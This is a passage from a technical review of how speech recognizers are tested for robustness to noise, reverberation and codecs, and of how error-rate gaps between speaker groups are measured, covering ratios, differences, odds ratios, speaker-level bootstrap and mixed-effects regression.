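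The aim is reasonable, since failing on barely audible damage is worse than failing on speech that hardly anyone could understand. But sound quality is a poor measure of how hard speech is to understand. In an experiment by de Oliveira and colleagues, listeners understood noisy recordings better than versions cleaned by any of five noise-removal programs, although the noisy recordings scored lowest on both automatic measures of quality. The two quality-scoring programs in Speech Robust Bench also give conflicting scores. DNSMOS gives speech slowed by an eighth a damage score of 17.6, while PESQ gives it 85.7, presumably because the changed timing no longer matches the original.

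The zero point of the scale is also arbitrary, since the team set the mean score at 50 and had no reason in the recordings to prefer that to 100. A mild treble boost has an average score of 11.6 and the loudest white noise 100.9, so the same rise in WER counts almost nine times as much for the treble boost. With a mean of 100, the scores would be 61.6 and 150.9, and the factor would be about 2.4.

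The unnormalized figures show whether this affects the comparison between recognizers. The normalized increases below cover audiobooks and TED talks, and the other columns cover LibriSpeech audiobooks alone:

| Recognizer | Noise, normalized | Rooms and echo, normalized | Clean WER | Rise in noise | Rise in rooms and echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 3.9% | 2.0 points | 3.0 points |
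| Canary | 4.4 | 15.3 | 1.7% | 3.0 points | 9.3 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 19.0 | 37.3 | 3.0% | 14.4 points | 21.8 points |

(The paper's appendix labels the last two columns as normalized, but its figure for Canary on accented Spanish, 205, is the one that the main text gives as unnormalized.)

The order is the same either way. Adding the average rise to the clean WER gives the WER under degradation, which is more useful in practice. In noise, Canary's WER on audiobooks was about 4.7% and Whisper's 5.9%, so Canary was more accurate despite being less robust. In rooms with reverberation or echo, Canary's WER was 11.0% and Whisper's 6.9%, so Canary's lower robustness made it less accurate than Whisper.

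Whisper large-v2 ranked first for robustness but only tenth on the Open ASR Leaderboard, while NVIDIA's Canary, which led the leaderboard at the time, ranked fifth for robustness. The overall robustness score is an equal average of nine categories, including synthetic voices and special effects such as pitch changes, which many users will never need. Averaging only the categories for noise, rooms and social gatherings moves Canary to fourth, just ahead of the NVIDIA Parakeet model that ranked second overall.

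Nearly two thirds of Whisper's overall score comes from recordings of meetings and dinner parties. The "clean" baseline for these is LibriSpeech, which has different speakers saying different things, so the difference in error includes the difficulty of casual conversation as well as the effect of the acoustics. The contrast between Canary's results in noise and in rooms is better evidence than its rank, because it is based on the same recordings before and after a known change.

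A recognizer that is robust to one kind of damage may not be robust to another. Against disturbances calculated separately for each recording, wav2vec 2.0 large was the most robust English recognizer. Its error rose by 31 points, compared with 54 for Whisper large-v2 and 62 for Canary.

### WildASR

In March 2026, Tay and colleagues released WildASR, a benchmark that covers newer systems and more languages. They tested Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o Transcribe, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen2-Audio, Deepgram's Nova 2 and ElevenLabs' Scribe V1 in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For each language, they used FLEURS recordings of sentences read aloud and conversations from MagicData. Other parts of the benchmark cover short or unfinished utterances, speech that mixes languages, and speech from children, older adults and accented speakers.

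The team degraded the recordings in five ways. It simulated reverberation, placed the microphone 4, 8 or 16 metres from the speaker in a simulated room, passed the speech through telephone codecs, and clipped the loudest parts of the waveform. For the fifth, called "noise gaps", it inserted three or five bursts of steady noise, each lasting 0.2 or 0.4 seconds, between pieces of speech.

The table shows the rise in English WER in percentage points. On clean audio, WER averaged 19.9% for conversation and 4.1% for read speech. The last two columns separate the recognizer with the largest rise on read speech from the others.

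| Degradation | Conversation, average of seven | Read speech, average of seven | Read speech, largest rise | Read speech, average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverberation | 12.0 | 5.3 | 24.9 (Nova 2) | 2.1 |
| Distant microphone | 6.1 | 11.7 | 65.0 (Nova 2) | 2.8 |
| Landline codec | 0.6 | 6.3 | 42.5 (Qwen2-Audio) | 0.3 |
| Mobile codec | 3.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 (Qwen2-Audio) | 0.8 |
| Noise gaps | 67.7 | 2.5 | 7.7 (Scribe V1) | 1.7 |
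| Clipping | 10.7 | 11.5 | 54.4 (Nova 2) | 4.4 |

On read speech, one recognizer accounts for most of the average in four of the six rows. With a distant microphone, six of the seven systems lost between 1.9 and 4.7 points, well below the average of 11.7. The averages are therefore a poor basis for deciding which degradation is worst.

Whether reverberation raises error more on conversational or read speech again depends on the measure. It added more than twice as many percentage points to the WER on conversational speech as on read speech. Relative to the clean WER, however, the increase was about 60% for conversation and 130% for read speech.

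Qwen2-Audio's failure with the landline codec is odd, because it lost only 3.0 points with the mobile codec and did slightly better than normal on Chinese speech through the landline codec. A general loss of intelligibility probably wouldn't produce this pattern, but repetitive output might. The researchers show one telephone recording for which a model returned little except the word "sigh", over and over.

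Noise gaps had the largest effect, but only on conversation. The English WER on conversation rose from 19.9% to 87.6%, although the team added at most two seconds of noise to each recording. For the other languages, Tay and colleagues counted wrong characters instead of wrong words. The character error rate on conversation rose to 139% in Japanese and 141% in Korean, but only from 15% to 25% in Chinese. On read speech, error rates rose by less than 7 percentage points in every language.

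Since these rates exceed 100% and the speech was intact, invented text probably explains much of the increase in Japanese and Korean. Large, recent systems can have this weakness too. Gemini 3 Pro had an average error rate of 3.8% on clean read speech and 61.2% on conversation with noise gaps. Tay and colleagues publish figures for each recognizer in each language only for read speech, so it is unclear how many systems contributed to the 67.7-point rise in English.

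Other kinds of damage also affected some languages more than others. The mobile codec added 28.0 points to the error rate on Korean conversation, 14.1 on Japanese and 10.4 on Chinese. It added 3.0 on English, but that figure is not strictly comparable because English errors are counted in words and the others in characters. Each language's conversations also come from a different dataset, so differences in topic or recording quality may contribute.

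To study rare failures, Tay and colleagues tracked Qwen2-Audio's errors as reverberation increased. The overall WER rose gradually, but the 90th-percentile error rose faster, and error varied more between recordings. A minority of the transcripts were therefore failing badly while the average still looked acceptable. The team used an algorithm that detects bends in curves to find the "elbow", the point where the 90th-percentile curve begins to climb more steeply. They suggest using the elbow as a limit beyond which a voice assistant could decline to transcribe instead of risking a wrong command.

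The elbow is a sensible warning sign, but it only marks where the slope changes and doesn't show whether the error rate is acceptable. A recognizer that is bad in every room has a steady curve and may have no elbow. The elbow's position also depends on which severities the tester includes, so elbows from different tests are not comparable. A developer would still have to decide how many failed transcripts are tolerable and set the limit accordingly.

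### People and recognizers in the same noise

People can follow speech that is much weaker than the noise around it. In the 2020 study of intelligibility prediction, listeners' speech reception threshold was −4.8 dB in babble and −8.8 dB in white noise. *Restoring speech intelligibility for hearing aid users with deep learning* (2022) reports a median of −5.8 dB for people with normal hearing, in noise with the same frequency balance as speech. At these thresholds, the noise is three to almost eight times as powerful as the speech.

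White noise was the easiest for the listeners, but older recognizers had particular trouble with it. In Shah and colleagues' tests, white noise raised the WER of wav2vec 2.0 large on audiobooks by 28.2 points, about twice as much as recorded noise did. Newer systems seem to have lost most of this weakness. For Canary, the two increases were almost equal, at 2.7 and 3.0 points. When Lebryk and colleagues added white noise at 10 dB to public test recordings in 2026, it had little effect on the overall WER of the models they tested.

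De Oliveira and colleagues, at the University of Hamburg, made a direct comparison in May 2026. Twenty people transcribed English recordings, about eleven seconds long on average, with noise from the WHAM! collection at SNRs between −2.5 and 10 dB. Seven recognizers transcribed the same 30 recordings. The table gives the percentage of words right, less any insertions, for the listeners and five of the recognizers:

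| Transcriber | Clean | Noisy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parakeet TDT v2 | 97.0% | 95.0% | 2.0 points |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 98.1% | 94.1% | 4.0 points |
| Human listeners | 95.1% | 85.6% | 9.5 points |
| Whisper base | 97.4% | 85.4% | 12.0 points |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 96.1% | 70.2% | 25.9 points |
| QuartzNet | 94.6% | 58.2% | 36.4 points |

In noise, the best recognizers made far fewer mistakes than the listeners. On the clean recordings, all the recognizers and listeners were within four points of each other, so a clean test would have barely shown how much they differed in noise.

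Some features of the experiment favoured the machines. The listeners came from diverse backgrounds, and each recording contained several largely unrelated sentences, which are hard to remember even when listeners can pause the recording. Listeners could also mark speech as incomprehensible, while a recognizer usually guesses and is sometimes right. Capping the error at 100% per recording limited the penalty for Whisper's loops. A professional transcriber with unlimited time would probably have done better than the average participant.

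*Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum* summarizes earlier experiments in which machines did less well against human listeners, particularly in pub noise and on second-language English. Differences in the listeners, the noise or the material may explain this. The evidence suggests that the best recognizers now match or surpass ordinary listeners in many kinds of noise, provided the speech itself is fluent and clear.

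In less ordinary conditions, people still seem to do much better than recognizers. Annotators who listened to samples from WildASR averaged a 4.7% error rate, whereas many of the recognizers' rates were several times as high. Tay and colleagues give only this one average for people, so readers cannot compare listeners and recognizers for each type of damage. A recognizer that outperforms people in café noise may still produce nonsense when a burst of noise separates two phrases, though a human listener would have little trouble.

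Removing noise before recognition helped the weaker recognizers but harmed the stronger ones. In the Hamburg experiment, the best of five noise-removal programs raised the accuracy of wav2vec 2.0 from 70.2% to 81.1%. All five lowered the accuracy of the human listeners, Parakeet and the large Whisper models. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that modern recognizers were trained on plenty of noisy speech but little speech with the artefacts that noise removal leaves. This would also fit the results of de Groot and colleagues, who found no benefit from noise removal on Dutch recordings made in real noise.

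### Which findings hold across benchmarks

The most consistent finding is that accuracy on clean speech poorly predicts accuracy on degraded speech. This holds for audiobooks with added noise, simulated rooms and the comparison with human listeners, and for recognizers from both 2020 and 2026.

Larger models tend to be more robust, with exceptions. Shah and colleagues found this pattern within the Whisper, Parakeet and wav2vec 2.0 families, but not within HuBERT, a family similar to wav2vec 2.0. The amount of training data had only a minor influence. Larger size did not consistently help in Goswami's reverberation test either.

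Very small models can fail in extreme ways. Saini and colleagues tested 24 open systems in simulated rooms. With the loudest noise, Whisper base had a WER of 117% and Whisper tiny 137%, although both are below 10% on clean speech. Most of the errors were insertions, because the models repeated phrases or made up sentences when the speech was faint or absent.

Compressed versions of larger models also fell behind in these rooms, though they did as well as the rest on close speech. In the Hamburg experiment, the compressed model Distil-Whisper lost only 4.7 points in noise, barely more than Whisper large-v3 Turbo. That test had no simulated rooms and capped the errors, and either difference could explain why compression seemed harmless there.

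Several studies agree that noise containing voices raises error more than steady noise at the same SNR. *Oído* (2026) describes a recognizer small enough to run on a five-dollar microcontroller. At 5 dB SNR, car noise raised the recognizer's WER by less than 0.3 points, kitchen or living-room noise by roughly 1 to 2, and cafeteria noise by 4.7 to 6.0. Babble from four talkers was among the hardest conditions. Babble was also harder for human listeners, who needed a higher SNR in it than in white noise.

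Reverberation often causes more errors than noise does. All three recognizers in the table for Speech Robust Bench got more words wrong in reverberant rooms than in noise. Lebryk and colleagues found that strong reverberation raised the WER of some models that white noise at 10 dB had barely affected. In *REMORA* (2026), which describes a voice-operated memory assistant, mild reverberation was as damaging as substantial noise. These results justify testing both, but reverberation and noise have no common scale of severity. A reverberation time of 0.5 seconds cannot be ranked against an SNR of 10 dB, so a tester can make either one look worse by choosing the levels.

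The type of error varies more. In the *REMORA* tests, almost all the errors caused by noise were substitutions, in which the recognizer wrote the wrong word. De Oliveira and colleagues also found mostly substitutions in recordings processed by noise-removal programs, but Whisper models made the most insertions when the original noise was loud.

The increase in WER varies so much with the language, the recordings and the recognizer that no general figure would be useful. In WildASR, the same bursts of noise added 2.5 points on English read speech and 67.7 on English conversation. The same landline codec added 42.5 points for one recognizer and nothing for another. A recognizer's results on English audiobooks are therefore a poor guide to its performance on Korean telephone calls.

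Models may already be familiar with the test recordings, which adds another uncertainty. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in most of the 11 models they tested for *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*. One of their tests uses words with two spellings, such as "color" and "colour". A model that matches each dataset's spelling more often than chance must be recognizing the dataset, because it cannot tell the spelling from the sound.

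Such familiarity can bias WER degradation in either direction. If it lowers WER on clean audio but noise disrupts this benefit, the increase looks larger than it would on new recordings. If the benefit persists under noise, the model can output words that it could not have identified from the audio alone, and the increase looks smaller.

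## Measuring error by speaker group

Testers usually compare speaker groups by a single figure, the gap between their WERs. The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020).

### A matched comparison

The team tested commercial recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The Black speakers lived in Washington, D.C., in Rochester, New York, and in Princeville, North Carolina. The white speakers lived in Sacramento and Humboldt County, California. The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds. Because age and gender also affect error rates, they matched the two groups' snippets on the speaker's age and gender, as well as on length. This left 2,141 snippets per group, with 19.8 hours of audio across both groups.

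The average WER across the five recognizers was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recognizer, the most accurate, had WERs of 27% and 15%, and Apple's, the least accurate, had 45% and 23%. The WER exceeded 50% for 23% of the snippets from Black speakers but only 1.6% of those from white speakers.

Matching on age and gender does not control for what people say, so Koenecke and colleagues also compared 206 identical short phrases spoken by Black and white speakers, such as "and then a lot of the". Microsoft's WER on these was 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, about the same ratio as before. Three public language models also predicted Black speakers' words slightly better than white speakers' words. The recognizers' difficulties evidently came more from pronunciation, rhythm or other features of the sound than from vocabulary or grammar.

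Recording quality is a possible confound, although the team used only interviews with generally good audio. The Princeville interviews, which had the highest error rates, were recorded on cassette tape in 2004, while all the others were digital. Speakers in Princeville also used the most features of African American Vernacular English, so comparing towns cannot separate the effect of dialect from that of tape. Tape does not explain the whole racial gap, because the digital recordings also show one. Their median WER was 31% in Washington, against 18% in Sacramento and 15% in Humboldt County. In Rochester, where the Black speakers used few of the dialect features, the median was 20%.

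These error rates are out of date, since the recognizers date from 2019, but the order of the groups has persisted. In 2026, Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognizers on Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands from 593 people in the United States, and every recognizer had its highest WER on Black speakers. The most accurate one, the larger Qwen3-ASR model, had a WER of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. Both rates are far below those of 2019. The ratio between them is larger, but short commands differ too much from interviews to show whether the disparity has grown.

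### Differences and ratios

The table shows the main gap measures for two invented groups. Their WERs are 5% and 10% in the clean condition and 20% and 30% after degradation.

| Measure | Calculation | Clean | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | worst − best | 5 points | 10 points |
| Relative difference | (worst − best) / best | 100% | 50% |
| Max/min ratio | worst / best | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Log ratio | ln(worst / best) | 0.693 | 0.405 |

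The difference has doubled, while the other three measures have fallen. Those three give the same information in different forms. The relative difference is the max/min ratio minus one, and the log ratio is the natural logarithm of the max/min ratio. Logarithms are convenient because swapping the two groups changes only the sign, and because changes between conditions can be calculated by subtraction.

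Ginjala and colleagues use the gap amplification ratio, which is the max/min ratio in the degraded condition divided by the max/min ratio in the clean condition. It is above 1 when the ratio between the groups has grown and below 1 when it has shrunk. Here it is 1.5/2.0, or 0.75. Its logarithm, −0.288, is the change in the log ratio.

The groups can also be compared by the difference in their WER degradation. The worse-served group's WER rose 20 points and the better-served group's rose 15, a difference of 5 points. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, defines fairness under degradation as requiring both that the groups have similar error rates on degraded speech and that their error rates rise by similar amounts from clean speech. A recognizer can meet the second requirement but not the first if the groups' error rates were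 already far apart on clean speech.

Ratios and differences can also rank recognizers in opposite orders. Ginjala and colleagues report these results for ethnic groups in Fair-Speech, without any added degradation:

| Recognizer | WER, worst-served group | WER, best-served group | Difference | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR, larger model | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.03 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 41.6% | about 26% | about 15 points | 1.58 |

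Measured by the ratio of word error rates (WER) between groups, wav2vec 2.0 is fairer than Qwen3-ASR, but it makes five times as many errors for Black speakers. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity" and recommend publishing each group's WER next to any ratio. Lin and colleagues also point out that a narrow gap between groups does not show that a system is fair if it works badly for everyone.

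With more than two groups, the groups with the highest and lowest WER may change between conditions. Suppose groups A, B and C have clean WERs of 5%, 6% and 10%, and degraded WERs of 16%, 12% and 20%. The max/min ratio falls from 2.0 (C to A) to 1.67 (C to B), while the ratio of C to A falls from 2.0 to 1.25. A tester interested in particular groups should therefore compare the same pair in every condition.

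Comparing only the highest and lowest error rates among many groups also exaggerates the gap. Lum, Zhang and Bower, in *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022), show that many common summary measures are biased upwards, so they can indicate a disparity where performance is identical. Suppose seven groups all have a true WER of 10%, and chance gives each measured rate a standard error of one point. The highest and lowest measured rates will then be 2.7 points apart on average, and the max/min ratio will be about 1.3 instead of 1. Chance has a larger relative effect when errors are rare, so it tends to inflate the clean ratio more than the degraded one. This can push the gap amplification ratio below 1 even when the degradation affects every group by the same proportion.

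### The choice of reference group

Testers can compare every group with a fixed reference, such as adult native speakers, instead of comparing the groups with the highest and lowest error. In *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025), Patel, Hutiri and colleagues compared several measures of the gap between groups on Dutch speech. They trained a recognizer on about 430 hours of speech from native adults, then tested it on five other groups, who either read aloud or talked to a machine.

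| Speaker group | WER, reading | WER, talking to a machine | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native teenagers | 21.5% | 38.6% | 17.1 points |
| Native older adults | 27.7% | 40.9% | 13.2 points |
| Native children | 41.6% | 48.7% | 7.1 points |
| Non-native children and teenagers | 52.2% | 58.2% | 6.0 points |
| Non-native adults | 57.2% | 59.4% | 2.2 points |

Every group had a higher WER when talking to the machine, but the average difference from the best-served group, the native teenagers, fell from 23.2 points to 13.2, and the max/min ratio fell from 2.7 to 1.5. The gap narrowed because the native teenagers' WER rose the most. The same could happen in a noise test, and reporting only the gap would make the harder condition look fairer.

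Patel and colleagues also measured the gap from a norm group, native adults in the test portion of the corpus that supplied the training data. For this recognizer, the average gap was 30.5 points for reading and 25.5 for talking to a machine. The norm group did not talk to a machine, so the second figure uses its telephone conversations instead. With this substitution, the small Whisper model's gap was only 1.6 points, because its WER was 54.1% on the norm group's telephone calls and averaged 55.7% on the five other groups talking to a machine. Measured from whichever of those five groups had the lowest WER, the gap was 18.9 points.

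Improving a recognizer can widen the gap between groups. Patel and colleagues retrained theirs with copies of the speech at different speeds and with SpecAugment, which hides parts of the spectrogram. On speech to a machine, the WER fell for all five groups, and the average fell from 49.2% to 41.4%. But the native teenagers gained the most, so the average difference from the best-served group rose from 13.2 points to 18.7. Choosing a recognizer by this difference alone would favor the original version, even though its WER was higher for every group.

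To report bias, Patel and colleagues recommend measuring each group's error rate relative to that of the best-served group. This works for recognizers whose training data is unknown, where there may be no obvious norm group. But a relative measure would also have made the older version of their recognizer look better, so it can't replace the groups' actual error rates.

### A constant disadvantage of 2 dB

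The measures can disagree even when a group's disadvantage is exactly the same at every noise level. Suppose that group B always needs a signal-to-noise ratio 2 dB higher than group A to get the same WER, and that WER follows an S-shaped curve:

WER = 1 / (1 + exp(0.5 × (SNR − t))),

where t is the SNR at which half the words are wrong, 0 dB for group A and 2 dB for group B. This gives the following results:

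| SNR | WER, group A | WER, group B | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 points | 2.69 |
| 5 dB | 7.6% | 18.2% | 10.7 points | 2.40 |
| 1 dB | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 points | 1.65 |
| −5 dB | 92.4% | 97.1% | 4.7 points | 1.05 |
| −10 dB | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.4 points | 1.00 |

As the noise gets louder, the ratio of the two groups' error rates keeps falling. The difference between the rates grows until the SNR is 1 dB, halfway between the groups' thresholds, and then shrinks almost to zero because both rates are close to 100%. With 10 dB as the clean condition, the gap amplification ratio is 0.61 at 1 dB. One tester could correctly report that noise had widened the gap more than twentyfold, using the difference, and another that it had narrowed the gap by 39%, using the ratio.

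The two curves are 2 dB apart along the SNR axis throughout. Testers can estimate this gap by measuring WER at several noise levels and comparing the SNRs at which the two groups reach the same WER, say 10%. The gap shows how much quieter a room one group needs, but estimating it requires a whole curve for each group. The method also works only for degradations with a scale of severity, such as noise or distance from the microphone.

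The odds ratio also stays constant in this example. The odds are the WER divided by (100% − WER), and group B's odds are 2.72 times group A's in every row. The constant ratio depends on the shape of the curve, and the odds have no meaning when insertions push WER above 100%. Within these limits, the odds ratio can help distinguish a growing disadvantage from a constant one.

In *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026) degraded the recognizer instead of the sound. They connected Whisper's large encoder to an LLM, removed the encoder's top layers two at a time, and retrained the connection after each step. The full system had a WER of 27.2% for the Black speakers in Fair-Speech and 13.7% for the Asian speakers. With eight of the 32 layers removed, the rates were 51.0% and 26.5%. The difference grew from 13.5 to 24.5 points, while the ratio fell slightly,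 from 1.99 to 1.92.

Kolluri and colleagues treat the WER of the worst-served group as their main measure, and by that standard the result is clearly bad for Black speakers. The odds ratio also rises, from 2.35 to 2.89. On this scale, Black speakers' disadvantage grew more than it would under a constant shift like the one in the 2 dB example.

Removing the first two layers had a smaller effect. Overall WER improved from 21.6% to 21.1%, but WER for Black speakers rose by 0.9 points, and they were the only group with a significant increase. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the smaller model.

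### Averaging over words, recordings or speakers

Before comparing groups, a tester has to decide how to average within each group. Here is an invented group of three speakers:

| Speaker | Recordings | Words per recording | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 20 | 5% |
| Second | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Third | 20 | 5 | 35% |

The recognizer made 95 errors on the three speakers' 1,000 words, so the pooled WER (total errors divided by total words) is 9.5%. Averaging the WERs of the 80 recordings gives 16.3%, and averaging the WERs of the three speakers gives 20%. The three figures differ because the first speaker accounts for 80% of the words, half of the recordings and a third of the speakers.

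Pooled WER is the right measure of the share of words a recognizer gets wrong in a collection. For conclusions about a group of people, *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends averaging within each speaker first, then across speakers. Otherwise, whoever talked the most influences the result the most. Koenecke and colleagues averaged over snippets, with an average of 51 from each white speaker and 29 from each Black speaker. Averaging over speakers could have given somewhat different results.

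Speaker averages give full weight to unusual cases, such as someone with a broken microphone. Herron and colleagues suggest leaving extreme speakers out of small groups, because their errors may have nothing to do with group membership. This is risky in a robustness test. If noise makes a recognizer loop on one speaker's recordings, removing that speaker removes the failure the test should detect. Publishing the results both with and without the extreme speakers is safer.

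### Why one speaker's recordings are not independent

Recordings of the same person share a voice, an accent and usually a microphone and a room. If a recognizer makes many errors on one of them, it will probably make many on the next. The fiftieth recording of a speaker therefore adds much less information about their group than the first recording of someone new.

Repeated recordings from the same speaker add less precision to a group's average error rate than independent recordings do. If each speaker contributes m recordings and the correlation between the error rates of two recordings by the same speaker is ρ, the variance of the group's average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent recordings. With 50 recordings per speaker and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 10.8, so a test with 5,000 recordings from 100 people is about as precise as one with 460 independent recordings.

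The 2020 study appears to treat all 2,141 snippets per group as independent, because its standard errors are very small, at 0.4 points for Black speakers and 0.3 for white speakers. The main result does not depend on this assumption. If speakers' WERs have a standard deviation of 15 points, as Herron and colleagues assume for more recent recognizers, the standard error of the difference between groups of 73 and 42 people is about 2.9 points. The measured difference of 16 points is more than five times as large.

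### Resampling speakers

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate the uncertainty of a WER. A tester draws recordings at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, and recalculates the WER. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. But drawing recordings one by one treats them as independent, which makes the interval too narrow.

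Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, solve this problem by drawing whole blocks of related recordings, such as all those from one speaker. To compare groups under degradation, a tester can

1. draw speakers at random from each group, with replacement, until each group has its original number of speakers;
2. keep all the recordings of each speaker drawn, in both their clean and degraded versions;
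3. calculate each group's WER in both conditions, and from these the difference, the max/min ratio and the gap amplification ratio;
4. repeat this a few thousand times;
5. take the values at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of each 95% interval.

Keeping the clean and degraded versions together matters because a speaker who is hard to recognize in one condition is usually hard to recognize in the other. Drawing the two versions separately would add variation that the experiment doesn't have.

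Liu and Peng tested the method on simulated errors from two recognizers whose true WERs differed by half a point. A correct 95% interval should contain the true difference in about 95% of the simulations. With blocks of 30 recordings and a correlation of 0.2, the ordinary bootstrap's interval contained it in only 54%, and the block bootstrap's in 95%. With a correlation of 0.05, the ordinary bootstrap's figure was still only 78%. On real meetings from the AMI corpus, where each block was one speaker in one meeting, using blocks made the interval about twice as wide.

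Some datasets do not identify the speakers. *Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (2022) describes a method that estimates which recordings belong together and then resamples the resulting blocks.

Recent fairness studies often still resample recordings rather than speakers. Ginjala and colleagues did so 200 times, which leaves only five results beyond each end of a 95% interval. Kolluri and colleagues used 2,000 resamples and calculated a p-value of 0.009 for the 0.9-point rise among Black speakers. Their 7,799 recordings probably came from fewer than 200 people, so the true uncertainty may be greater. But the comparison was paired, so each speaker's general difficulty cancels out, leaving only the variation in how the smaller encoder affected each speaker's results.

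Resampling speakers does not correct the upward bias of the max/min ratio. Lum and colleagues found that naive bootstrap intervals for such summary measures often fail to contain the true value, because each resample adds more chance variation between the groups. Comparing two groups chosen in advance avoids the bias that comes from picking the extremes.

### Regression with speakers and conditions

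Resampling can show how uncertain a gap is, but it cannot adjust for other differences between the groups. Liu, Veliche and Peng (2021), in *Model-Based Approach for Measuring the Fairness in ASR*, do both with a mixed-effects Poisson regression. The Poisson distribution describes counts, in this case the number of word errors in a recording. The model assumes that the expected number of errors, λ, follows

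log λ = log N + μ(group) + r(speaker) + θ·x.

The first term, log N, makes the expected errors proportional to the number of words in the reference. The second is the effect of the speaker's group. The third is a random effect, a separate adjustment for each speaker, normally distributed around zero, that accounts for the similarity between a person's recordings. The last term adjusts for other measured properties x, such as age or the existing noise in the recording. The difference between two group effects is the log of the ratio of the groups' WERs, so a difference of 0.69 means one group has twice the WER of the other, all else being equal.

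Liu and colleagues first tried the mixed model on simulated groups with identical true error rates, each with 100 speakers and 50 recordings per speaker. When speakers varied a lot, an ordinary bootstrap over recordings falsely found a significant difference in 42.6% of the simulations. The mixed model falsely found one in 5.2%, close to the intended 5%.

A second simulation included a confound that raised errors by about 11% and was present in 90% of one group's recordings but only 10% of the other's. The simple comparison reported a false difference between the groups 83.3% of the time, while a regression that included the confound did so 5.1% of the time. Background noise could be such a confound if one group tended to record in louder homes.

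They then compared WER for men and women on LibriSpeech's two standard test sets. A ratio below 1 means men had the lower WER.

| Test set | Speakers | Ratio and 95% interval, ordinary bootstrap | Ratio and 95% interval, mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 40 | 0.86 (0.76 to 0.97) | 0.88 (0.67 to 1.14) |
| Harder | 33 | 1.34 (1.23 to 1.46) | 1.28 (0.93 to 1.76) |

With the ordinary bootstrap, the recognizer is significantly better for men on one test set and for women on the other. With the mixed model, neither difference is significant, which is more believable given about 20 men and 20 women per set. However, the mixed model's intervals are wide, and on the harder set the interval includes a WER 76% higher for men than for women, so the result does not prove that the recognizer is equally accurate for men and women.

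To test whether degradation affects groups differently, the model needs a term for each combination of group and condition:

log λ = log N + μ(group) + κ(condition) + γ(group, condition) + r(speaker) + u(speaker, condition).

Here κ is the effect of the degradation on the reference group, and γ is the additional effect on another group. For two groups, exp(γ) is the gap amplification ratio. If γ is zero, the degradation multiplies both groups' errors by the same factor. The last term allows the degradation to affect individual speakers differently. Without it, strong effects on a few speakers could appear as an effect on their whole group.

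This regression has the same weakness as ratios. In the 2 dB example, going from 10 dB to 1 dB gives a γ of about −0.49, which looks like a narrowing gap even though group B's disadvantage is constant. Loops are another problem, because the Poisson distribution assumes that the variance of the error count equals its mean, and a single recording with a hundred inserted words can make the variance much larger than the mean. A negative binomial model allows more variation and usually suits such data better.

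Regression can adjust only for recorded confounds. To check for hidden imbalances, Herron and colleagues suggest comparing groups that should not differ, such as people in different parts of middle age, when voices change little. A large gap between them suggests that the groups differ in something other than age.

### A leaderboard built on regression

*ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) uses the mixed-effects model to rank recognizers by a combination of accuracy and fairness. Its leaderboard tests each recognizer on 2,648 recordings, a tenth of Fair-Speech. For each attribute, such as gender or ethnicity, the regression predicts a WER for every group. The group with the lowest predicted WER scores 100, the group with the highest scores 0, and the others score in between. The attribute's score is the average of these group scores, weighted by group size.

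This scaling discards the size of the gap. If men have a WER of 5% and women 6%, men score 100 and women score 0, and the scores would not change if women had a WER of 50%. With only two groups, the average is the percentage of the sample that belongs to the group with the lower WER.

The size of the gap between speaker groups affects the fairness score only through a significance test. If the p-value is below 0.05, Rai and colleagues multiply the attribute's score by p/0.05. A p-value of 0.04 lowers the score by 20%, and one of 0.001 lowers it by 98%. But for the same gap, p-values also shrink as the test set grows, so the same recognizer would probably get a lower fairness score on the full dataset than on a tenth of it.

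The final score is 10 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the overall fairness score to the WER. Whisper medium scored highest of the five recognizers, at 29.4. The smallest Whisper model had the best fairness score, 64.8 against 56.6 for medium, although its WER was four times as high (24% against 6%). The group WERs and the ratios from the regression would be more informative than these scores.

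### How many speakers a comparison needs

Herron and colleagues give a formula for the number of speakers needed in each group:

n = 2 × (z_a + z_b)² × s² / d²,

where d is the gap that the test should be able to detect, s is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and z_a and z_b depend on how much risk of error the tester accepts. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, z_a is 1.96 in a two-sided test, which looks for a gap in either direction, and 1.645 in a one-sided test. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, z_b is 0.84.

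With s = 0.15 and d = 0.10 (a gap of 10 percentage points), Herron and colleagues calculate that each group needs about 35 speakers. This matches a two-sided test, but they describe a one-sided test, which would need only about 28. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so detecting a gap of 2 points with the same variation between speakers requires about 880 people per group, more than there are in all of Fair-Speech.

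Tests of more accurate recognizers may need fewer speakers, since the variation between speakers tends to shrink as error rates fall. If s were 0.05 instead of 0.15, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect a gap of 2 points.

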